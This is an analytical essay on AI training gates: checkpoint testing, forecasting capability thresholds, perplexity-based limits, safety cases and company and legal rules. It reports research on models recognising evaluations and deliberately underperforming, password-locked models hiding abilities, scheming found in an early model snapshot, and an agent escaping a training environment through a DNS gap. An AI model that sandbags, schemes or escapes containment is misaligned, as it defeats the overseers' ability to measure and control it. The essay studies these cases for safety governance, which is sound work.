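According to DeepSeek, the extra training for R1 cost about $294,000, about 5% of the $5.6 million it reported for training the base model. The share would be smaller if, as US agencies allege, the $5.6 million figure is too low. A 5% increase in computation wouldn't have triggered a test under a rule that requires one at each doubling, or at each fourfold increase.

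If DeepSeek had run the same reinforcement learning on a checkpoint from halfway through pretraining, it would probably have predicted much of the improvement. But developers now spend far more on this stage than DeepSeek did, and running it in full on every checkpoint would be like finishing the model several times. Testers instead run a short version and have to guess how much more the full one would add. Heron was forecast to score 46, but it would cross the threshold if full post-training added 20 points more than the short version had.

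The company can also test during reinforcement learning, and should test most often then if it expects most of Heron's hacking ability to come from that stage. These checkpoints are easier to assess because the model already follows instructions and uses tools. But there is less reason to expect progress to follow a straight line, since the company can change the tasks and rewards from week to week.

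The model might also recognise the test, which is a more awkward problem. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 records of conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Newer models are presumably better at this.

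Recognising a test is harmless if the model does its best anyway, but some models don't. Apollo Research's *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024) describes an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved almost all of a set of multiplication problems. When the researchers left it a document saying that its arithmetic skills would be removed if it scored above 50%, it solved only about a third. The setup was artificial, and multiplication isn't dangerous. But a capability threshold puts a model in much the same position, because a high score has consequences that the published policy describes.

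Fine-tuning the checkpoint before the test also helps. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations of the task often brought the ability back without the password. These models hid the ability because researchers had trained them to, so the result may not carry over to a capable model that is actively trying to fail. The method also needs good demonstrations, which become harder for people to supply as models overtake the experts.

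A model halfway through training is probably worse at recognising tests than the finished one, which may be an advantage of testing early checkpoints. This is part of Apollo Research's case for testing during the training run. The advantage matters most for assessing a model's intentions, and less for predicting what the final model will be able to do.

### When outsiders tested, and when they came late

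Outside testers can find serious problems in an unfinished model. In 2025 Apollo Research tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 and saw so much scheming and deception that it advised Anthropic not to use that version, even internally. Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card, the report that accompanies a release, and said it had since largely fixed the problem. It could act on the warning because more training can change a model's behaviour. A warning that a snapshot has become too good at hacking is harder to act on, because nobody knows how to remove that ability reliably.

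METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) looked at the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. It concerned their ability to speed up AI research, one of the abilities for which Anthropic has a threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold already.

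METR published this on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date in question. Meanwhile, Anthropic had finished training two more unreleased models, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in Anthropic's policy also seemed to her to have been crossed already.

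This wasn't a test of checkpoints. METR's staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviewed researchers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying the work was separate from the company's plan for embedded evaluators. Anthropic may also have heard METR's doubts before the public did. But the case suggests that people with unusually good access can still disagree about whether a model crossed a line months earlier. If Heron's testers can't settle by November whether a finished model crossed a line, they are unlikely to settle it for a checkpoint by day 20.

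Outsiders can't check who was right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details could help others go faster.

OpenAI's agreements of 16 November let METR and three other organisations assess models during training, which comes closer to meeting the too-late objection. None of those assessments seems to be public yet.

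### A checkpoint past the threshold

Even an excellent test can show that a checkpoint is past the threshold only after that checkpoint exists as a file somebody can steal.

Suppose Heron crossed the threshold just after the day-15 test, and the company finds out on day 30. At a 2% yearly chance of theft, the chance that the weights are stolen during those 15 days is about 0.08%. At 10%, it is about 0.4%. Both are small next to the risk of keeping the weights for years, so a test that leads the company to delete them or lock them away avoids most of the theft risk, unless a spy was already in the network.

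To avoid even the small risk, the company has to act on a forecast and stop training while every checkpoint it has tested is still below the threshold. That is harder to do, because engineers who want to stop will have to argue from a projection when the model has passed all its tests.

Two weeks' warning also leaves time only to stop the run, since even Anthropic's recent security work delayed a run by more than a month. A company that wants security in place when Heron becomes dangerous needs a forecast made well before the run begins.

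### Forecasting from smaller models

The usual method is to train a few small versions first. If Heron's makers train models with a thousandth, a hundredth and a tenth of the planned computation, they can plot the scores and extrapolate to the full size. The two smaller models together use little more than 1% of the planned computation. The largest uses 10%, but it is also the most informative because it leaves the shortest distance to extrapolate.

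Companies keep such experiments private, so outsiders have tried something similar with published models. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the test scores of about 100 public models from many developers, without training any of their own. They found that a few underlying numbers accounted for nearly all the differences in the scores. Within each family of models, these numbers rose steadily with the logarithm of training computation. Families differed mainly in how much ability they gained from a given amount of computation.

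In one study, a curve fitted to weaker models could predict the performance of stronger ones. Several abilities that had looked sudden followed a smooth S-shaped curve that could be predicted from small models. Models' scores on simpler tests could also predict how well models such as GPT-4 would do at tasks that involve acting in several steps.

This method appeals to companies because somebody has already trained the small models. Heron's makers would only have to place their own model family on the chart, perhaps by training two or three small models. But Ruan and colleagues were predicting how existing models would perform on existing tests. Their curves also describe computation spent on pretraining, and a new kind of reinforcement learning can improve a whole family's performance without warning.

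In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied how to predict behaviour that is too rare to see in tests but can still turn up in use. A tester may try a few thousand prompts, while the released model will get billions. They measured how likely each test prompt was to produce the unwanted behaviour and found that the largest of these probabilities grew predictably as they added prompts. This let them forecast some behaviours, including help with dangerous chemistry, for up to about 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. The method would let Heron's testers learn more about a checkpoint from a short test, but they could not use it to predict how the next checkpoint will behave.

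People's forecasts have been less accurate. In the same post, Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's estimate for Anthropic was close to 2. Greenblatt follows this subject closely and was still well short, though he was not forecasting a particular model's score. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Once scores reach the top of a test's scale, forecasters can't extrapolate from them.

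### Pachocki's proposal

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure that doesn't run out of range in the same way. He argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. He also published OpenAI's own figures.

To measure log-perplexity, an engineer takes text that the model didn't train on and records the probability the model gives each token, based on the tokens before it. The token's score is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, so it is 0 if the model gave the token a 100% chance, 0.69 at 50%, and 2.3 at 10%. Log-perplexity is the average score over the whole text, and lower is better. It is the same loss that pretraining reduces.

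Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI's figures come from code in its internal codebase. The third column below converts each figure into the probability the model typically assigned to the correct token, assuming the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Log-perplexity | Model | Typical chance given to the correct token | Ability that OpenAI associates with it |
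|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | GPT-4 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Several | Above 45% | Major advances in hacking and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | An unnamed model | 47% | Answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.7 | Future models | About 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" in that last window. He doesn't know what they will be, and says developers may not be testing for them today. He also thinks AI could bring a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining as early as 2027, so the window might arrive sooner than we would expect from past progress.

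He proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. His example of such progress is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. The Standard reported that Sam Altman backed the idea.

Two independent studies support the link between prediction and ability. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues) studied checkpoints from a family of models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, strongly predicted performance on 74 multiple-choice tasks regardless of model size, and was a better guide to the models' behaviour than size or training computation. *Compression Represents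 Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that the average test scores of about 30 public models rose almost linearly with how well they predicted text.

Perplexity has advantages for a company that wants to stop training before a model reaches a threshold. Engineers can compute it for any checkpoint in minutes, without fine-tuning. During pretraining it usually follows a smooth curve that they can extrapolate to the end of the run. A model would also have difficulty faking a worse score, because pretraining corrects bad predictions.

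Scores are difficult to compare between companies. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, objected that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers the score per token. Suppose two models predict the same program equally well, each with a total score of 200. One company's software splits the program into 250 tokens, so its model scores 0.80 per token. The other's splits it into 300, so its model scores 0.67 and appears to have gone past the window, even though it predicts no better.

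OpenAI staff replied that this was easy to adjust for and that the company hadn't made a specific proposal. They are probably right about the arithmetic, since dividing the total by the length of the text in bytes would give both models the same score. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested reporting it that way, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Microsoft also showed that a direct comparison is possible by measuring its MAI-2 Base model, with OpenAI's permission, on the same text using the same tokens. It got 0.819, close to the base of GPT-5.6 Sol.

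The choice of test text is still a problem. OpenAI can't give its private code to every rival, and a company that trained mostly on code would score better on it than one that trained on novels. Manheim's complaint was also partly about fairness, because he thought a company proposing a common rule in good faith shouldn't leave others to explain why the rule needs adjusting.

Perplexity also misses a great deal of progress. According to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering perplexity at all. Mowshowitz points to OpenAI's chart, where GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little despite being released almost three years apart. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens during that time, which may partly explain the small difference. But if the chart is roughly right, a limit set just below GPT-4's score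 in 2023 would have allowed nearly everything OpenAI achieved before 2026, including reasoning models.

It is also unclear how low the score can go. Writers make arbitrary choices, so no model can predict text perfectly, but nobody knows where the floor is. Pachocki expects small improvements near that floor to bring larger leaps in ability, so the line would have to be most precise there, where it is also hardest to know what it means.

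Pachocki didn't set a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that he didn't specify who would verify that a company had met the milestone. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Manheim's post, thought a developer could easily raise a model's perplexity while losing almost none of the abilities it cared about. Manheim considered most other measures easier to game. They agreed, though, that limiting pretraining alone wouldn't be enough. A company that stopped Heron's pretraining at 0.71 could keep running reinforcement learning on the same base model for as long as it liked.

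## What do AI companies require of themselves before training?

A limit on perplexity like the one Pachocki proposed would be a training gate, a condition that a company must meet before a training run may start or continue. AI companies have already set several gates for themselves. They differ mainly in what triggers them, which matters because a company that waits for a test of the model will have the weights before it has the result.

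### What triggers a gate

Heron's makers know before training how many chips they will use and for how long, so they could require stronger security for any run above a certain size without having to test or predict anything. But the amount of computation is a crude guide to danger. The rule would apply to an enormous weather model, and it would miss gains from reinforcement learning that uses little computation, like DeepSeek's. Companies have mostly used computation to decide when to test a model rather than whether they may train it, as Anthropic did when it tied testing to fourfold increases.

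Companies could act on a forecast instead. If small versions of Heron suggest that the full-sized model will reach the hacking threshold, the company can secure its servers before training it, as METR recommends. The gate is then only as reliable as the forecast, and people eager to train have a reason to forecast a low score.

Under most written policies, the company trains a model, tests a checkpoint, and stops or adds safeguards if the score is too high. A test result is more reliable than a forecast, but it comes only after training has begun.

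OpenAI has recently begun to require an approved safety case, a structured argument that a training run is acceptably safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes how developers could use safety cases to justify training a model as well as releasing one. When nobody knows whether a model is dangerous, requiring a safety case delays training until somebody has argued convincingly that the run is acceptably safe, whereas a rule triggered by test results lets training continue until somebody finds a problem.

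### The rules of four companies

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety policies that 12 companies had published by December 2025. All of them except Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI had set conditions for halting development.

The table covers four of the largest developers. The rows for Google DeepMind and Meta show their policies as of December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI have two rows each because they have added rules that go beyond their main policies.

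| Company and rule | Trigger | What must be in place | When it binds | Who can waive it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, policy of February 2026 | Anthropic judges that its safeguards are inadequate and that it has a significant lead | Adequate safeguards | During development | Anthropic (the duty lapses if it has no such lead) |
| Anthropic, announcement of 30 November 2026 | Start of pretraining for the next generation | Stronger protection of the weights, and better alignment | Before training | Anthropic, which decides when it is satisfied |
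| OpenAI, framework of April 2025 | Tests find "High" or "Critical" ability | At High, security controls during development and other safeguards before release. At Critical, the other safeguards during development too | During training and before release | OpenAI's leadership, under a board committee |
| OpenAI, guidelines of September 2026 | Starting or continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run | An approved safety case | After pretraining, before and during reinforcement learning | Senior reviewers, any of whom can refuse |
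| Google DeepMind, framework of September 2025 | Tests find a "Critical Capability Level" | Safeguards suited to that level | During development and before release | Google's internal review bodies |
| Meta, framework of February 2025 | Meta finds a "critical" risk that it cannot reduce | Development stops | During development | Meta's leadership |

Only Anthropic's November announcement applies before pretraining. All the other rules let a company train a base model first.

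All four companies have also left themselves room to respond to what rivals do. Anthropic's February policy depends on its lead over rivals. OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that whether it adopted its recommended measures might depend on whether other developers did the same. Meta counts only threats that its model would "uniquely enable", so its model could stay below the threshold if a rival's model had already made the same attack possible.

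There is a decent reason for these clauses, since locking Heron away achieves little if anyone can already download an equally dangerous model. But each company judges for itself what its rivals have done, and several companies could relax their rules in turn, each citing the previous company's decision.

### Anthropic from 2023 to February 2026

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, came close to what METR later recommended. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The policy required Anthropic to have the next level's security in place before training a model that would need it, and to pause training if its models' capabilities outpaced its safeguards.

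Anthropic (2024) kept this link in a more detailed version of the policy. The company had to show that a new model was well below each capability threshold, and if it couldn't, it had to treat the model as having crossed the threshold. The chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer made that decision. Anthropic could train models above the threshold only after showing that it met the higher standard, ASL-3. If it had a model that it couldn't protect well enough, even with temporary measures, it was supposed to delete the weights.

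This was a serious rule about the hazard that begins once the weights exist. It also handled uncertainty sensibly by requiring the people who wanted to continue to prove their case.

Anthropic first adopted the ASL-3 protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for biological weapons. By then the weights existed, and outsiders had already tested an early snapshot. Some of the security may have been in place sooner, but the company didn't formally declare that it met the standard until release. The standard had also narrowed since 2024, when it required protection against theft by Anthropic's own employees. The version applied in 2025 excluded sophisticated insiders.

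In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the pledge to pause in version 3 of the policy with promises to report regularly on the risks of its models and publish a plan for improving its safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer hold back a model for lack of safeguards if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that Anthropic wouldn't help anyone by stopping training while its competitors carried on.

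The change mattered within months. The 2024 policy set a threshold for models that dramatically speed up AI research, and Anthropic expected any model past that threshold to need security strong enough to stop governments from stealing it. In November 2026 Anthropic said that it met its threshold for dramatic acceleration (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Since no leading developer seems to claim security that good, the 2024 policy would probably have required a long pause. Instead, Anthropic kept selling its models and released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

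### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had raised the safety and security standards it must meet before training its next generation of models. Pretraining would start in January instead of November. He said Anthropic would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by then.

The company is using the time to better protect the weights and to improve the data and tasks that shape a model's behaviour. Before using major new training methods, it will also assess whether they would make a model harder to monitor, Mathur reports. More than 100 employees, including some senior technical leaders, are moving to this work, and dozens have already moved.

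This gate is stricter than anything in the February policy. Under that policy, Anthropic could have argued that its lead was too small to oblige it to wait, since by Amodei's account American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The gate is also stricter than a pledge the company made in June, which Tech Trenches says would have applied only if every rival slowed down too.

The new standard is vaguer than the 2024 one, though. The 2024 policy listed the attackers Anthropic had to keep out and the evidence it had to gather, so an outsider could at least see what the company had promised.

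The delay also doesn't cover post-training, which has produced a growing share of recent gains. Anthropic can keep running reinforcement learning on its existing base models, and those models can become more dangerous while the next run is delayed. However, the company has paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve.

### Does waiting alone achieve anything?

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial". If Anthropic's lead over American rivals is three months, six weeks is almost half of it. He estimates that Chinese developers are six to 12 months behind, so six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of that lead. He has also written that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably lost a large part of a lead of several months. Rivals don't have to wait when Anthropic does. Constantin notes that the day before Amodei's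 essay came out, Google DeepMind credited AI self-improvement for a leap by its Gemini model.

It is hard to tell how much the delay costs. Anthropic kept releasing products, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). But investors may not have been reacting to the delay. Tech Trenches points out that the shares were joining a major stock index that evening, which forces some funds to buy.

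A company that falls behind might also make the world less safe, if a careless rival then builds the most dangerous model first. This argument is weaker for theft. Suppose a careful company has a 2% yearly chance of having its weights stolen and a careless one has a 10% chance. If the careful company starts training six weeks later, it avoids about a 0.2% chance of theft and the careless company's risk stays the same, so theft becomes slightly less likely overall. Waiting would make things worse only if the careful company would have used its lead to reduce other people's risks, for example by finding flaws in widely used software and getting them fixed before the rival's model could exploit them.

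Amodei thinks a careful company also changes its rivals through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few people do this, other companies become much more interested in the practice. He admits that the effect is stronger when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

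Zvi Mowshowitz finds this unconvincing. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he says that Anthropic's strategy draws others into both a race towards superintelligence and a race towards better safety. He considers this a bad deal because he thinks even Anthropic's standards are woefully inadequate. Recent events give some support to both views. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators almost immediately, but no other large developer seems to have announced a delay to pretraining.

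Companies could also agree to wait together. In September Amodei urged them to set common standards voluntarily while laws were still being written, and to let embedded evaluators check compliance. But he also wrote, in an essay summarised in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, that some of the most useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint body by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

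### The 14-day wait

Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment and says the period may grow. He wants a law to require 60 to 90 days.

The wait gives people two weeks to study Heron before Heron can help write the code or build the training tasks for Heron 2. It doesn't protect against theft of Heron's weights, which already exist.

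Work on security, alignment and safety is exempt once Anthropic has cleared the model for internal use. That makes sense if Heron is well behaved, because the company gets better safeguards sooner. But if Heron is misaligned, it could do the most damage through safety work. A safer rule might let the new model find security flaws during the two weeks, because people can check what it finds, but not let it design the tests that its successor must pass.

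Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety work. Safety work is hard to separate from capabilities work, even in good faith. For example, if Heron finds faulty exercises in the reinforcement learning data, fixing them makes Heron 2 less likely to cheat and probably more capable.

### OpenAI and Astra

Under its first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI scored a model's risk after accounting for its safeguards. The company could develop a model further only if the score was "high" or lower, as ZDNET's *OpenAI unveils new safety plan for frontier AI models* reported at the time. OpenAI's leadership made the decisions, and the board could reverse them.

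The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework set two thresholds. A model at High needed safeguards before release. A model at Critical also needed them during development, even if the company didn't plan to release it. OpenAI's reason for treating Critical differently is close to METR's, since the danger doesn't depend on release. For hacking, the framework also required the company to halt further development until it had worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need.

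GPT-6 Astra was the first test of the rule. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. Employees were probably already using the model by then. OpenAI extended its monitoring to all of Astra's tool use and paused work that didn't meet tighter controls. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), some Astra training met the new standards and continued, while a significant number of tasks remained on hold until engineers could move them to better-secured systems. OpenAI said this caused significant costs and delays. It classified Astra as Critical on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later.

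In Astra's case, OpenAI's strictest requirements started to apply only after the company had the weights of a model that might be able to break into many well-protected systems. A thief inside the network in July could have taken much the same model.

The rule still did some good by delaying the next run, though it took effect too late for the model that triggered it. OpenAI acted 25 days before it reached a firm conclusion, which is what a company should do with a near-threshold model. It restarted its largest planned reinforcement learning run on 28 August, after testing its safeguards on smaller runs.

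OpenAI might have acted sooner if it had relied on a forecast, but it would have needed to know in advance where the threshold was. In August the company said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that mostly dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Anthropic had a similar problem in 2024, when it listed hacking as an ability to watch without setting a threshold for it, and put off specifying the full safeguards for AI research until its models got closer.

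Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that companies should publish rough versions of such commitments before they understand the risks, then improve them as they learn, much as they do with their products. He says proper risk management could easily take decades to develop, which is too slow for AI. He expects early versions to be vague and poorly justified, and thinks critics should look at how often companies revise them and whether they resolve the open questions. Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic.

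His argument is reasonable, but a company that learns from experience should sometimes tighten its rules and sometimes loosen them. Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its security standard just as it was about to apply it, and dropped its pledge to pause when its models were getting close to the next thresholds. Critics also saw some loosening in OpenAI's 2025 revision. TechRider's *Manipularea și dezinformarea, eliminate de OpenAI din lista riscurilor critice* reported that Steven Adler accused the company of quietly reducing its commitments because it no longer required tests of fine-tuned versions. Both companies have mostly tightened their rules since July 2026, but only after models had broken out of their test environments.

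### Safety cases for training runs

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argues that a company should have structured safety documents before it continues any frontier run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration, because each new level of ability makes models complex in ways that are hard to predict. It doubts that the safety argument for an AI model can yet be as rigorous as one for an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

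*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by Bu Shuqing on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's safety guidelines for AI training in detail. The team running the training has to explain how it will keep the model from learning bad behaviour, contain it and monitor it. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report with an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to answer that report.

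The documents then go to senior leaders, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run. If somebody later finds a problem that undermines the argument, such as a new security flaw, the company must be ready to pause every run that relies on that argument. The senior person in charge of a run is responsible for its safety case, and this counts in their performance review.

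Giving each reviewer a veto is better than leaving the decision to the chief executive alone. All the reviewers work for a company that wants the run to go ahead, but one reviewer who holds out can stop it. OpenAI hasn't said whether anyone has used the veto.

The guidelines also require a run to pause automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time. This might not have helped much with the September run, when an agent got out through a gap in the settings for DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* explains. A reviewer acknowledged that run's alert, but the run continued for hours. OpenAI already had a rule from August that staff should pause an activity if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that an alert about a likely serious breach was false. Unless the September alert fell outside that rule, staff missed the deadline by about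 two hours.

In November OpenAI built part of the process into its computers. Under a system called Control Room, every research job in which a model acts as an agent must link to an approved safety case (Raj, 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*). The software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and it refuses all requests if Control Room fails. Once somebody decides to stop a job, its output ends within 35 seconds. This makes the rule much harder for a busy researcher to ignore, but it doesn't help people decide faster, which was the slow part in September.

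A safety case also depends on its assumptions, and OpenAI's assumption about internet access failed in September. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that safety cases for frontier AI have significant limitations compared with established practice in other industries. Anthropic researchers wrote in 2024 that it wasn't yet obvious how to make a safety case against some threats from models capable of sophisticated strategy. If Heron might be hiding its intentions, its good behaviour in tests is weak evidence, so the company has to base its safety case on how well it can contain Heron.

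The guidelines don't cover pretraining, internal use or release. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* notes the gaps on internal use and release. The pretraining gap matters more for the too-late objection, because Heron's base model could sit on the company's servers for weeks before anyone has to write a safety case, and in that time a government could steal it and finish training it.

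### Reviews at each stage

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes how safety cases fit into a longer process. A model starts in research, where OpenAI trains and tests it in sealed environments without live internet access. It can then move to internal use, and later to release. OpenAI requires a safety review before each move.

During training, OpenAI relies mostly on containment and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust the model's behaviour. Once employees are using the model, they give it access to the web and to the company's code and messages, which containment would prevent. OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment and on controls built into the software around it.

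The review before internal use could prevent a lot of harm inside the company, since staff can't give Heron their passwords until it passes. But the review happens after training. The research stage comes first, and OpenAI doesn't describe a review for entering it, apart from the safety case for reinforcement learning. The oversight is also looser than it first appears, because OpenAI says its internal advisory group "may" review its decisions, with oversight from a board committee.

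OpenAI has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for complying with Californian and European law. It applies to models the company has released and, for some risks, to models it uses internally, so it doesn't require anything before training either.

### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

A few hours after Amodei's essay on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a proposal for the whole industry. They want limits on how far AI may surpass people, and these limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would also have to show that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. Altman and Brockman suggest basing the thresholds on perplexity alongside other tests.

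The first threshold would depend on whether people can reliably monitor a model. OpenAI chose this because it has found that models become harder to monitor as they get more capable, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Altman and Brockman argue that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if they couldn't understand what it was doing.

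Common limits would keep a cautious company from losing ground to its rivals, because every developer would have to wait at the same point. OpenAI said its September pause came at a "real competitive cost" and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rival companies follow similar standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

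Unlike OpenAI's existing rules, the proposal could also work before training. A company could forecast whether a pretraining run would pass the limit and prepare its safeguards first. But OpenAI still hasn't set the first limit, and InfoCom notes that OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would have. A News quotes Altman and Brockman as saying they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, but it is hard to hold a company to that until somebody defines the point at which it would have to stop.

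### Who checks the checkers?

Every rule in the table depends on a company's judgement of its own model, and the company loses money if it decides to stop. Some companies have given outsiders better access to reduce this problem. The four organisations that signed agreements with OpenAI on 16 November can get checkpoints, source code, training data and time with researchers, depending on what they are assessing. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will analyse OpenAI's models during training.

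Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to check four claims, including that training didn't reward models for undermining their developers. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, even when it is evidence for a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz reports that if OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so.

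This should make it harder for OpenAI to approve a weak safety case without anyone noticing. If Heron's makers claimed that their monitors could catch a misbehaving model, Apollo could test the claim and publish its doubts. But its reports may come out long after the run, and the published terms don't give it a veto. Mowshowitz, writing about Anthropic's similar plans, worries that a company could meet a requirement for risk reports without taking it seriously, and that nobody has explained what would happen if an auditor found a report inadequate.

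Both companies concede that their own rules aren't enough. Amodei wrote that even if most developers followed safety standards, one that didn't could put the public at risk. In September OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said that AI-accelerated development "demands more than voluntary commitments" and called for mandatory national rules, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*.

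## What do laws and proposed rules require before training?

Amodei and Lehane both want lawmakers to bind every developer, which no company's own policy can do. But a law's duties, like a company's training gate, can come too late. If they start at release, or when a test shows that Heron is dangerous, somebody may already have copied the weights.

The table shows what the main laws, promises and proposals would ask of Heron's makers at each stage.

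| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Before training | During training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Security, a means of shutdown, a written safety protocol | Follow the protocol | Assess the risk and add safeguards (also before internal use) |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | In force since January 2026; from January 2027 | No condition on starting a run | Follow the company's own published framework | Publish a report on the model |
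| EU AI Act and its code of practice | In force; the code is voluntary | Notify the European Commission of a large run | Security and lighter tests | Full safety report |
| Seoul commitments | Voluntary | Assess the risk "as appropriate" | Assess the risk "as appropriate" | Assess the risk |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Nothing specific | Monitor abilities and alignment | Keep monitoring |
| Amodei's five principles | Proposal | Assess the risk; a regulator may block the run | A regulator may block the run | Outside tests; a regulator may block release |
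| MIRI's draft treaty | Proposal | No run above a fixed size | Inspection | No separate test |

No law now in force makes a company show that its weights will be secure before it starts a run. California nearly passed one.

### California's vetoed bill

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication) to train, at a cost of more than $100 million. Before the initial training of such a model, the developer had to protect it against theft and misuse. The protection had to be reasonable given the risks, including "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled and well-funded hackers who get into a network and stay there.

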